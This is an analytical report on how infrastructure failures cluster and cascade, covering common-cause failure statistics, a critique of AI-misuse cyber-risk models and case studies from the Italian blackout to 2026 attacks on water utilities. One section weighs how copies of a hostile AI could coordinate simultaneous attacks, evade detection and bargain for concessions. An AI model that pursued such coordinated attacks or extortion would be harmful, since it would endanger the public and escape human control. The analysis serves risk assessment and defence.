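Many systems can fail together without anyone planning it. A storm can damage everything in its path, and a faulty update can stop every computer that installs it. A war gives separate groups a reason to attack in the same week. News of a software flaw can also lead separate criminals to attack at about the same time, because they know that the owners of the affected systems will soon repair it.

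American planners have grouped rare events that could do great damage to the grid by their effects, whether or not they involve an attacker. Troutman Energy Report's *NERC and DOE Release Bulk Power System Risk Report* (2010) describes a workshop that NERC and the US Department of Energy held on such events. The workshop concentrated on coordinated cyber and physical attacks, pandemics, and a third category that covered both geomagnetic disturbances, in which solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and electromagnetic pulses, which a nuclear weapon can cause.

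Separate attackers responding to a shared trigger can produce much of the overlap that a single controller would. If the 30 outages all fall at random within one 30-day month, for instance because a new flaw was published, an average of two are under way at any given time that month. Three or more overlap about 32% of the time. Real attackers' timing is unlikely to be fully independent, so it is often fairer to compare a coordinated attacker with a crowd reacting to the same news.

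Reliability engineers have studied common-cause failure for decades because it defeats the usual safeguard of installing a spare. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, says that such a failure requires both a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. For a software bug, the coupling factor is that the components run the same program.

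Engineers often describe the strength of the coupling with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives a usual range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values if the components share an environment, design or maintenance.

Even a small beta factor makes simultaneous failure much more likely. Suppose a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If failures are independent, three pumps will all fail once in a million attempts. With a beta factor of 5%, one failure in 20 has a shared cause that stops all three pumps, so all three fail about once in 2,000 attempts. A fourth identical pump would hardly lower that rate, because the shared cause would stop it too.

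The beta factor describes pairs of components well but is a poor guide to how many in a large group will fail together. Lagos and Ávila compared six mathematical models of shared shocks, all set to give any two components the same chance of failing together. With 30 components and a beta factor of 5%, the average number that failed in the first failure event ranged from 1.05 to 1.91, depending on the model. With a beta factor of 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15.

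Averages also hide how likely extreme outcomes are. In the model with the lowest average, a shock disables everything or nothing. By its formulas, at a beta factor of 5%, about one in 570 first failures disables all 30 components. In the model with the highest average, each shock has an independent 5% chance of disabling each component, and only about one shock in a million disables ten or more. Someone who observed only pairs of components could not tell the two models apart. Anyone who tried to infer the risk of a national failure from incidents that affected two companies or two sectors would have the same problem.

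Records of common-cause failures are sparse. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together. American nuclear plants have some of the best data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that for one class of motor-driven pump, about 1.1% of failures in a redundant pair involved both pumps. When the cause was environmental, such as heat or debris, about 3.5% did.

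Such events have become much rarer. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 a year in American plants in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. They note that the decline makes estimation harder. Their data also cover each reactor unit separately, and researchers were still planning a limited study of failures across units at the same site. Even this industry's figures therefore don't directly measure simultaneous failures in a bank, a grid and a telephone network.

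The usual defence against common-cause failures is diversity, which means using different designs for the same job. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), another study of nuclear controls, finds that diversity reduces these failures but never removes them completely. An attacker with a separate way into each system weakens this defence, because the systems can then fail together without sharing a flaw or a location. But diversity still means the attacker has to find all those ways in.

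A single controller can time its attacks more precisely than a crowd responding to the same news, and it can combine attacks on different kinds of systems. It can also offer to stop, which no member of a crowd can do on behalf of the rest.

### A risk model that adds attacks up

Published estimates of AI's effect on cyber risk do not necessarily capture any of this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, two of them on infrastructure facilities. In simplified form, each model calculates:

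Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team first estimated these quantities for attackers without useful AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change the quantities in one of the ransomware models, and language models simulating experts did the same for the other kinds of attack, including those on infrastructure. In seven of the nine attack models, AI available at the time raised the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

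The formula gives the same expected damage for one coordinated attacker as for many separate ones making the same total number of attempts. If 30 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $30 million. If one attacker makes all 300 attempts, with the same chance and damage, the expected damage is still $30 million, whether the 30 successes fall on one day or across the year. The formula does not include when an outage starts or how many others are under way.

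Averages also leave out whether successes are correlated. Suppose an attacker tries 30 systems and has a 10% chance with each. If the chances are independent, the average is three successes, and the probability that all 30 attacks succeed is one in 10³⁰. If every attack depends on one shared flaw that works everywhere or nowhere, the average is still three, but the probability that all 30 succeed is 10%. Expected damage is the same in both cases if total damage is the sum of the damage to each system, but only the second case gives the attacker a realistic chance of exhausting a country's reserves.

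Murray and colleagues give a range as well as an average, but the range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much worse a bad year could be than a normal one. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest modelling extreme events separately, since decision-makers may want to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. They also distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of targets, from an attack, which has only one. They calculate risk per attack, and in one model they treat the shared preparatory steps as certain to succeed.

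These choices suit the model's purpose of comparing how AI helps criminals and states carry out familiar kinds of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper by much of the same team, is meant to extend to loss of control over AI, but does not claim to cover diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time. It also avoids steps whose outcome would determine which path an attack takes.

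The existing models could represent overlapping attacks if each simulated success had a start date and a duration, and if the damage per day depended on how many others were under way. Adding dates and durations is easy, since the models already estimate the number of successful attacks a year. Adjusting the damage requires an estimate of how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures, and there are few past cases to learn from. Until a model includes both, a low figure for expected damage is weak evidence against a coordinated catastrophe.

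### The costs of coordination

Coordination makes each of the controller's 30 successes harder to obtain, which the comparison so far has left out. A criminal who breaks into one company can act the same day, whereas the controller has to keep the first intrusion secret until the last one is ready.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that defenders have a 2% chance each month of discovering any given intrusion, and that the attacker must hold 30 of them for six months. If discoveries are unrelated, the attacker still has about 27 at the end. If one discovery exposes all the others, the attacker has only a 2.6% chance of reaching the end undetected. If just one discovery in ten exposes the rest, the chance of avoiding such a discovery is about 70%.

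The result therefore depends mostly on how much defenders can learn from one intrusion and whether they share what they learn. If a company removes an intruder and tells nobody, the other 29 intrusions stay in place.

A coordinator must also predict the effects of many attacks together. If each of 30 attacks has an independent 0.8 probability of working as planned, about 24 will work, but the chance that all of them will is about 0.1%. This is a problem for an attacker whose plan relies on every part, but not for one who needs only ten successes. Even a single attack's effects are hard to predict. In the power-flow simulations, the outcome of a cascade depended heavily on settings and on operators' responses, and nobody can rehearse on a whole country. A larger failure than expected could cut off the attacker's own connections or destroy something it had hoped to bargain with.

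### What copies of one AI would change

The leaders of a human conspiracy must also recruit skilled people, divide the work, settle disputes and trust everyone not to talk. Copies of one AI could avoid much of this. They would start with the same skills, and none would need to be paid. They might also need to communicate less, since copies with the same information would tend to reach the same decision.

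Working in parallel could also shorten the wait. In the example where one discovery exposes everything, cutting the wait from six months to one raises the chance of staying hidden from 2.6% to 55%. This assumes that faster work is no easier to notice, which may be false.

Copies of an AI are less certain to share goals than skills. If an AI aims to survive, each copy may aim to preserve itself rather than the others. Copies that work on different systems for months also accumulate different information, and may come to disagree about when or whether to act.

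The similarity between copies of one AI is also a weakness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats components as a common-cause group when they are similar in characteristics such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Copies of one AI would usually share the same mission, manufacturer and maintenance, and they would share the same environment if they ran in the same data centres. If one copy misunderstood a power grid, the others would probably make the same error, so having a thousand copies check the plan would add little. The beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, could be close to 100% for such an error.

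A behaviour that gives one copy away may also give away the rest, and a developer who learns to recognise or disable one copy can try the same method on the others. An AI could reduce this risk by making its copies less alike or by working with different AI systems. But this would bring back some of the coordination problems that copying had removed, because the members of a mixed group have to communicate, and each must judge whether the others still have the same goals.

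## How accidents and storms have spread from one sector to another

When infrastructure fails by accident, the failure often spreads to a second sector but seldom much further. The best evidence comes from a database at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, whose staff searched the news daily for serious failures worldwide. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs et al., 2009) drew on the database when it held more than 2,375 incidents. Fewer sectors set off failures in others than many dependency models suggest, and news reports hardly ever described cascades between sectors that depended on each other. Roughly three in ten of the European failures followed from another failure, and the original failure directly caused more than four-fifths of those. Some of these chains stayed inside one sector, so the share that crossed between sectors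 was lower.

The same team repeated the analysis with more than 4,500 events in *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) and reached the same conclusions. TNO's records later grew to more than 9,550 events, which caused about 12,400 services to fail through cascading, or about 1.3 per event.

*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) analysed news reports and found that cascades were not rare, but that they followed a small number of one-way paths centred on energy and telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. According to the paper, experts had been giving governments a more alarming account, describing cascades as potentially catastrophic, extremely hard to predict and increasingly likely.

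Cascades in this record therefore affect many sectors but pass through few steps. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2015), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, note that failures rarely reach infrastructure four or five steps from the start. Energy and telecommunications serve many sectors directly, so a blackout that stops trains, telephones and shop tills has caused three failures, each one step away. The Dutch *National Risk Profile 2016*, which also draws on TNO's data, lists telecommunications, the Internet and transport as the services most sensitive to cascades, so telecommunications is often disrupted by cascades as well as being a common source of them.

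### What the databases could miss

The database relies on news reports, and journalists cover failures that many people notice. Operators seldom publish their near misses, so the database lacks most of the small faults they contained, which makes cascades look more common than they are. Journalists also notice stranded trains more easily than a control room that has lost its data link, so the database could miss telecommunications failures that fed back into the grid.

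TNO's data also covered less than five years, from 2005 to mid-2009. A disaster that happens once every 50 years on average has about a 9% chance of occurring in a period that short.

By contrast, Bahmani (2026), in *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, studied only disasters that had cascaded, 43 of them from 1980 to 2025. The most complex averaged 7.6 steps and the moderately complex 6.5, a difference that could be due to chance. These counts include landslides and other secondary hazards, so they are not comparable with TNO's. Severity depended less on the number of steps than on which services failed. Disasters most often grew worse when power, water, transport or fuel was lost. Bahmani also linked each failure to an underlying weakness, and 38% of the 1,052 links concerned a lack of backups or spare capacity.

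Bahmani sampled only disasters that cascaded, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often cascades happen, and it excludes war, terrorism and sabotage. But it does show that cascades can run through more steps than those in the news data.

Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. That conclusion is reasonable for everyday accidents, which usually start in one sector while the others still work and can help. It is less convincing for an attack that starts in several sectors at once, because the backups and repair crews that normally stop a cascade might fail too. But the record gives an attacker little reason to expect that one failure would set off a long chain of others.

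### Italy, 2003

Shortly after 3 a.m. on 28 September 2003, a power line in Switzerland touched a tree and disconnected. *After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003*, a first statement by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, called this "a normal operational problem". About 20 minutes later, a second Swiss line disconnected, followed almost immediately by all the lines between Italy and the rest of Europe.

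Italy had been importing a large share of its electricity. When those imports suddenly stopped, the grid's frequency fell (Berizzi, 2004, *The Italian 2003 blackout*). An automatic system disconnected customers to restore the balance, but not enough of them. Within about two and a half minutes of Italy's grid separating from its neighbours', the mainland and Sicily had no power, which affected about 56 million people. Schauer et al. (2018) report that the blackout lasted twelve hours and cost about €1.2 billion, although power did not return to Sicily until the evening. The failure stopped near the Italian border, where neighbouring operators cut about 3,500 megawatts of generation to keep their own grids in balance.

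In the network literature, this blackout is the standard example of two networks bringing each other down. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the power and communications networks, which let failures pass back and forth between power stations and the servers that control them.

The official inquiry does not support this account of the collapse. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems (2004), UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) named two primary causes: the failure to reconnect the first Swiss line and Swiss operators' slow reaction afterwards. Neither involves a server that lost power. The timing also counts against this account, because a communication site with even a few minutes of battery power would have kept running throughout the collapse.

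Communications mattered in another way, because operators in two countries had to agree by telephone on what to do. They later disagreed about who had been slow. Switzerland's federal energy office (SFOE) said that the Swiss network coordinator had immediately asked Italy to cut an excess of about 300 megawatts, and that the Italian operator responded too slowly. The Italian and French energy regulators ran their own inquiry (AEEG and CRE 2004). They complained that the Swiss office had given them no information and that it wanted the grid companies to take part, which the regulators considered incompatible with independence.

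The network account is more plausible for the hours after the collapse, when telephone batteries were running down while crews tried to restart the grid. Even then, it is easier to show that power failures harmed communications than that communication failures harmed the grid. An earlier model of the same Italian networks calculated how a loss of power would affect Internet traffic. Banerjee and colleagues criticise it for including no way for communication failures to affect the grid in turn.

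The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared Italy's blackout with three others from August and September 2003, in North America, London, and Denmark and Sweden. In every case, a trivial first event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other problems that happened to be present.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 developed faster than people could respond. The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, all the demand on both national grids. More than 50 million people lost power. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

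The European investigation had a 49-member panel chaired by experts from two unaffected grid operators. ENTSO-E lists several factors: oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections in Spain, and uneven ability to stabilise the system. The central problem was high voltage. Generators disconnect to protect themselves when voltage rises too far, but some of them had been holding it down, so each disconnection could push the voltage higher and trigger the next. As in Italy, the cascade that caused the blackout happened inside the power grid and did not depend on failures in another sector.

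Outside the grid, some effects were immediate and others took hours. Trains stopped at once, and rescuers had to reach tens of thousands of passengers. Card payments failed in many shops. Mobile networks gradually failed over the afternoon as their batteries ran out. According to Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, traffic in Portugal fell by about half immediately and was down about 90% within five hours. In Spain, it fell by about 60% at first and was later down about 80%.

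Those figures suggest that much of the first drop came from homes and offices whose own equipment had lost power, even where the network still worked. The later drop is consistent with batteries running out. If the power had returned after an hour, people would have had much less trouble with their telephones.

The separation from France protected the rest of Europe. Operators then restored the grid with the help of connections to France and Morocco and black starts, in which power stations restart without outside supply. Most hospitals kept working on generators, and the power came back before fuel shortages became a national problem.

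### Texas, 2021

The February 2021 freeze in Texas is the clearest recent case of failures in two sectors making each other worse. Many Texan power stations burn natural gas, and gas wells, processing plants and some pipeline equipment need electricity. The cold damaged both systems just as people were using more electricity and gas to heat their homes.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC published a joint inquiry later that year. Frozen equipment caused about 44% of the outages and other failures at generating units in the affected region, and fuel problems, mostly gas shortages, caused about 31%. Gas production fell mainly because of frozen equipment and bad weather, but loss of electricity accounted for roughly a fifth of the decline. Fallen power lines cut off some gas facilities. Blackouts ordered by grid operators cut off others, because most facilities had not asked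 to be exempt.

If those shares can be multiplied, only about 7% of the generator failures (31% of 21.5%) happened because power loss cut the gas supply to generators. The cold itself caused most of the damage by hitting both the power and gas systems directly. But the grid had very little margin left, so even a small feedback between them mattered. Early on 15 February, the grid came within about five minutes of disruption that could have disconnected many more generators and blacked out most of the state.

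Operators prevented this by cutting power to customers, by up to 20,000 megawatts at the worst point. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Water systems lost pressure as pipes burst and pumps stopped, and more than 14 million people had their water supply disrupted or had to boil their water. The deliberate cuts lasted almost three days and ended as the weather warmed and generators came back online.

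Texas also shows why the length of an emergency matters more than the number of sectors that fail in the first hour. In the Italian and Iberian blackouts, most people had power again within a day, before food, water and fuel ran critically low. In Texas, the power shortage continued through several freezing nights, and more than 200 people died, many of them from the cold.

### Failures that began with telephones and software

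When telecommunications fail without a blackout, we can see how much the power grid depends on them. In 2004, a broken water pipe flooded a major telecommunications centre in Rome. According to Stergiopoulos and colleagues, the water disabled the centre's main power supply, backup generators and batteries. The airport closed its check-in and baggage services, and banks and post offices had delays. The city's power distributor lost its remote monitoring and control, but their list of effects does not include a power cut.

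On 8 July 2022, a much larger failure in Canada cut off service for about 26 hours to more than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of the country's main telephone and Internet companies. The consultancy Xona Partners, which reviewed the outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that it happened because a configuration error during an upgrade had overloaded the core of the network.

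Debit payments failed almost immediately because Interac, the national debit card system, relied on Rogers. Shops could still take cash and many credit cards. Emergency calls failed because many phones stayed connected to Rogers's masts, which were still transmitting, and did not switch to a competitor that could have completed the call.

Rogers's staff also relied on the failed network to talk to each other and manage its equipment, so they needed about 14 hours to reach the records that revealed the cause. The failure slowed its own repair, but this loop was confined to one company. Rival networks and the power grid kept working. The outage ended when Rogers repaired its network, and the main Canadian carriers later agreed to help each other in emergencies.

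On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, made computers running Microsoft's Windows crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries had trouble that morning, as did some American emergency call centres.

This was mainly a common-cause failure, since each organisation would have had the same problem even if it had been CrowdStrike's only customer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But staff had to repair many of the others by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Power grids and telephone networks mostly kept running, partly because much of their equipment does not run on ordinary office computers.

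Of these accidents, the CrowdStrike case came closest to the effect of a single controller, because one action disabled systems in many sectors within hours. Those sectors recovered very differently. Many companies were working again the same day, while Delta needed most of a week because it had lost track of where its crews were.

Outages can also cluster without any known common cause. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had failures within a week, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Some organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had discovered, and the director of national intelligence blamed the security agency's outage on such repairs.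 This shared pressure to make quick changes may have made overlapping outages more likely, without anyone coordinating them. Officials could find it hard at first to tell such a coincidence from an attack.

### Which dependencies matter most

The table ranks dependencies between sectors for an emergency lasting several days. No inquiry measured all the dependencies on one scale, so the order is a judgement based on these cases and on the backup times in the *National Risk Profile 2016*.

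| Rank | What depends on what | How fast failure spreads | How far it reaches | What can stand in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telecommunications on power | At once without backup, otherwise within hours | Everyone in the blackout area, and services elsewhere that need its data | Batteries for about two hours at many Dutch masts; generators while fuel lasts |
| 2 | Transport and fuel sales on power | At once | The blackout area and the roads around it | Diesel trains and manual traffic control; most petrol stations have nothing |
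| 3 | Power on natural gas | Hours to days | A whole region, mainly in severe cold | Stored fuel and other kinds of power station |
| 4 | Payments and emergency calls on telecommunications | At once | All customers of the failed network | Cash, or a second network |
| 5 | Water on power | At once on upper floors, much later elsewhere | The blackout area | Generators and stocks; Dutch suppliers must be able to manage for ten days |
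| 6 | Power on telecommunications | Usually slow | Mainly the speed of repair | Local automatic controls and staff on site |
| 7 | Power and telecommunications on payments | Probably weeks | Suppliers, staff and customers | Credit and delayed bills |

Telecommunications' dependence on power ranks first because a power cut disrupts networks quickly, the disruption affects almost everyone, and backup power soon runs out. Losing telecommunications also slows repairs to everything else. Transport ranks second because repairs also depend on crews, spare parts and diesel arriving by road. The *National Risk Profile 2016* predicts that roads will become congested in a long blackout as people try to leave, while petrol stations can't pump fuel.

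The ranking would change with the length of the emergency. Water would hardly matter outside tall buildings in a blackout of a few hours, but after two weeks it could matter more than telephones. Natural gas would rank much lower in a country that generates little electricity from it, or in a mild season.

Backup power is also less reliable than stated backup times suggest. According to the *National Risk Profile 2016*, experience suggests that about 10% of emergency power systems don't work when needed. A country with 1,000 protected sites should therefore expect about 100 of them to lose power at the start of a blackout.

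Other services can fail for indirect reasons. In the profile's scenario for a long blackout, an airport has emergency power for its lights but closes after several hours because it has no running water and can't dispose of its sewage. Communication with trains may last about eight hours on backup power. Sewage systems overflow later because nobody can pump them out. An attack on the grid alone would therefore cause losses over hours and days.

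### Loops and one-way streets

Power and communications depend strongly on each other mainly during repairs. In the cases above, every blackout disrupted communications, but the communications failures in Rome and at Rogers did not cause a blackout. A grid can usually run for a while on local controls. To restart one, however, operators must coordinate many power stations and crews, and they may have only a few hours before their telephones fail. If the power cut outlasts the telephone network's backup batteries, the loss of communications can delay the restart and prolong the cut.

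Electricity and telecommunications may be becoming more dependent on each other. The *National Risk Profile 2016* warns that "smart" equipment makes infrastructure depend more on electricity and data, while older alternatives such as landline telephones disappear. If grids come to need constant contact with a control centre, a telecommunications failure could start a blackout as well as delay its repair. In the network models, coupling becomes dangerous when the grid depends on telecommunications in this way.

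Payment systems are mostly disrupted by failures in other sectors rather than the cause of them. They stop when power or telecommunications stop, but a power station does not shut down because its customers can't pay that day. A payment failure would affect other sectors more slowly, as suppliers stopped extending credit or workers went without wages. The public's reaction would spread the disruption faster. The *National Risk Profile 2016* says that a failure of any major payment process could reduce confidence in the financial sector, with possible unrest and a run on the banks. Shops and petrol stations would be affected quickly, and unrest would be worse around the days each month when many payments fall due. A government might therefore face intense pressure over a payment failure even if the power stayed on.

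In places like Texas, gas and power systems depend on each other, although protecting gas facilities from deliberate power cuts weakens this loop. Power and liquid fuel are also interdependent, because backup generators need diesel, and diesel deliveries need powered pumps, passable roads and working communications. This dependence has almost no effect on the first day, when tanks are full, but it grows stronger as they empty. The Dutch profile found no clear agreements on who should receive emergency supplies in a large-scale failure, and predicted a dispute over diesel once hospitals, water plants and town halls began to run short.

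## What deliberate attacks on infrastructure have achieved

Cyberattacks on infrastructure have so far harmed the public much less than accidents have. The first one known to have cut off electricity, in Ukraine in December 2015, left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. If each customer represents a little over two people, that is at most 3 million person-hours without power. The Iberian blackout of 2025, an accident, comes to about 600 million if we again assume that everyone's power stayed off until the end. Attacks have done less harm even though some hit dozens of sites on the same day. Either hitting many sites at once adds little, or the most capable attackers have not yet tried to cause as much damage as they can.

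### Ukraine's power cuts

On 23 December 2015, attackers disconnected substations belonging to three regional electricity distributors within about half an hour of each other. US government investigators found that intruders had also entered three other organisations without disrupting their operations. Staff restored power in one to six hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. The distributors' control systems took far longer to repair, and the companies were still running with restrictions two months later.

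The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit one transmission substation near Kyiv. It cut off power equal to about a fifth of the city's night-time demand for a little over an hour, until staff again restored supply by hand. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to cause physical damage that would occur after power was restored, but failed because of their own mistakes. If Dragos is right, the outage would have been longer without those mistakes.

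In April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer emergency team said it had stopped a cyberattack on an energy company. A deputy energy minister said the attack could have cut power to about 2 million people. Hackers did cause a power cut that October, at one organisation's substations, during a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, disclosed the attack 13 months later but did not say how many people lost power or for how long. The missiles did more lasting harm, because crews need only minutes to close a switch that hackers have opened, but weeks or months to replace a burnt transformer.

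In 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers from a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the first two power cuts and other attacks. Mandiant blamed the October 2022 attack on the same unit, which researchers call Sandworm. Russia denies responsibility.

### Two attacks that spread beyond Ukraine

The American charges also covered NotPetya, destructive software that began to spread in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Within hours it had disrupted Ukrainian banks, ministries, shops and transport. Staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand, but the national grid stayed on. The software also spread through international companies' internal networks to dozens of countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

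The software spread no further than the networks it could reach. Some companies recovered in days and others in weeks. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that Maersk still had an intact copy of a vital directory only because a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline before the software arrived.

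NotPetya did more economic damage than any other attack discussed here, and its makers had the least control over it. An attack like that suits someone who only wants to destroy things, but not someone who wants concessions, because NotPetya's makers could not have stopped it in return.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Several thousand were in Ukraine and the rest were elsewhere in Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, but the turbines kept generating under automatic control. The satellite was undamaged. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, and full recovery took weeks.

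The military effect is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the armed forces had relied mainly on other links. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

During a period of snowstorms and low temperatures in Poland, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attacks did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat, for reasons that differed by site.

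At the wind and solar farms, the attacker damaged equipment at the points where the farms connect to the grid. The local distribution company lost communication with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attacker had planned the attack in advance and partly automated it, so striking 30 places in one morning did not require a separate team for each.

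Models of coupled networks differ on what a power station does when it loses contact with its control centre. The Polish farms kept running, as the German turbines had in 2022, but both events happened while the rest of the grid was stable. Operators sometimes need generators to reduce output or help steady the voltage, and losing control of 30 farms at such a time could do more harm.

The large heat plant had a narrower escape. The attacker had been inside its network for a long time, had stolen sensitive information about its operation, and could move freely between its systems. When the attacker tried to run a program to destroy data irreversibly, the plant's security software blocked it. The heat stayed on because that one defence worked at the last step. The attack therefore doesn't show how long the plant could have run without its computers, how quickly staff could have rebuilt them,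 or what would have happened to almost half a million customers in freezing weather if the defence had failed.

According to CERT Polska, the manufacturer was an opportunistic target with no connection to the energy companies, although the attacker coordinated the timing and used the same destructive program as at the heat plant. One attacker can therefore hit several targets at once without planning the attacks so that each loss makes the others worse.

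More than seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed a parallel attack on a second, smaller heat plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. This attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for use in the plant, interrupting the joint production of heat and electricity. Operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and customers did not lose their heat. The investigation took more than three months. The January report did not include this attack, which had the clearest physical effect of the campaign, and other attacks may have effects that remain secret.

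Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which service they worked for. In January, CERT Polska found that the infrastructure behind the attacks overlapped heavily with that of a group known as Static Tundra and Berserk Bear, among other names. Nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to this group before. In July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service (SC Media, *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB*, 2026). The security company ESET instead links the destructive program used in one of the incidents to Sandworm, with moderate confidence (Interaktywnie.com, *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*).

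### American water systems in the summer of 2026

The largest recent campaign by number of sites hit small American water utilities, five months into a war between the United States and Iran. On 26 and 27 July 2026, it reached more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, counted more than 100 targeted systems nationwide in July and found no significant disruption.

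Other counts are lower because they measure different things. The think tank CSIS mapped publicly reported attacks, and its figures add up to 55 in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota (listed in *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). In a notice, the FBI mentioned utilities in at least seven states and said that only some of the activity degraded water operations. In Minnesota, a system counted as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone's water supply changed (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, 2026).

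One of the more serious failures was in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, where the well and treatment plant stopped. The town asked residents to save water for a few hours while they used what was stored in the water tower. Its mayor said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) that workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communication with some of its water and sewer equipment until Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running and water levels did not change.

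CSIS graded the damage from an attack in Georgia as "medium" and from all the others as lower. The attackers locked operators out and shut down a pump station, which reduced water pressure and raised the risk of contamination. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice.

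Elsewhere, utilities reported pressure loss and flooding, and some had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials had no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe.

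The damage stayed small because the plants had stored water, spare copies of their settings, and staff who could run the pumps by hand. But stored water runs out, and manual operation needs people. Cavendish, Vermont, has just two water and wastewater operators, one of whom McLaughlin interviewed, and a utility that small could not run its plant by hand around the clock for weeks without help. The campaign's 100 targets were also fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 150,000 water systems in the United States.

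It is uncertain whether one controller directed all these attacks. Minnesota's investigators saw similarities in timing and technology but had not established that the same culprit was behind every incident. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah describes the campaign as opportunistic disruption of poorly defended sites. Shah doubts that Iran's leaders ordered it, since the war had damaged their communications and they had decentralised command. Middle-ranking operators may have acted on their own, in which case the attacks would look more like separate responses to the same war than a single plan.

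American officials have also disagreed in public about who was responsible. The intelligence agencies first judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks. By 10 August they were confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had carried them out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). They did not formally attribute the attacks, partly because they were still debating which group within the Guards was responsible. One source suggested that officials were also reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had blamed Minnesota's state government and said he did not think Iran was the culprit. CSIS reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Guards, claimed the attacks as a warning to the United States to back down, although McLaughlin had reported on 12 August that neither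 Iran nor the group had taken credit.

### Single sites

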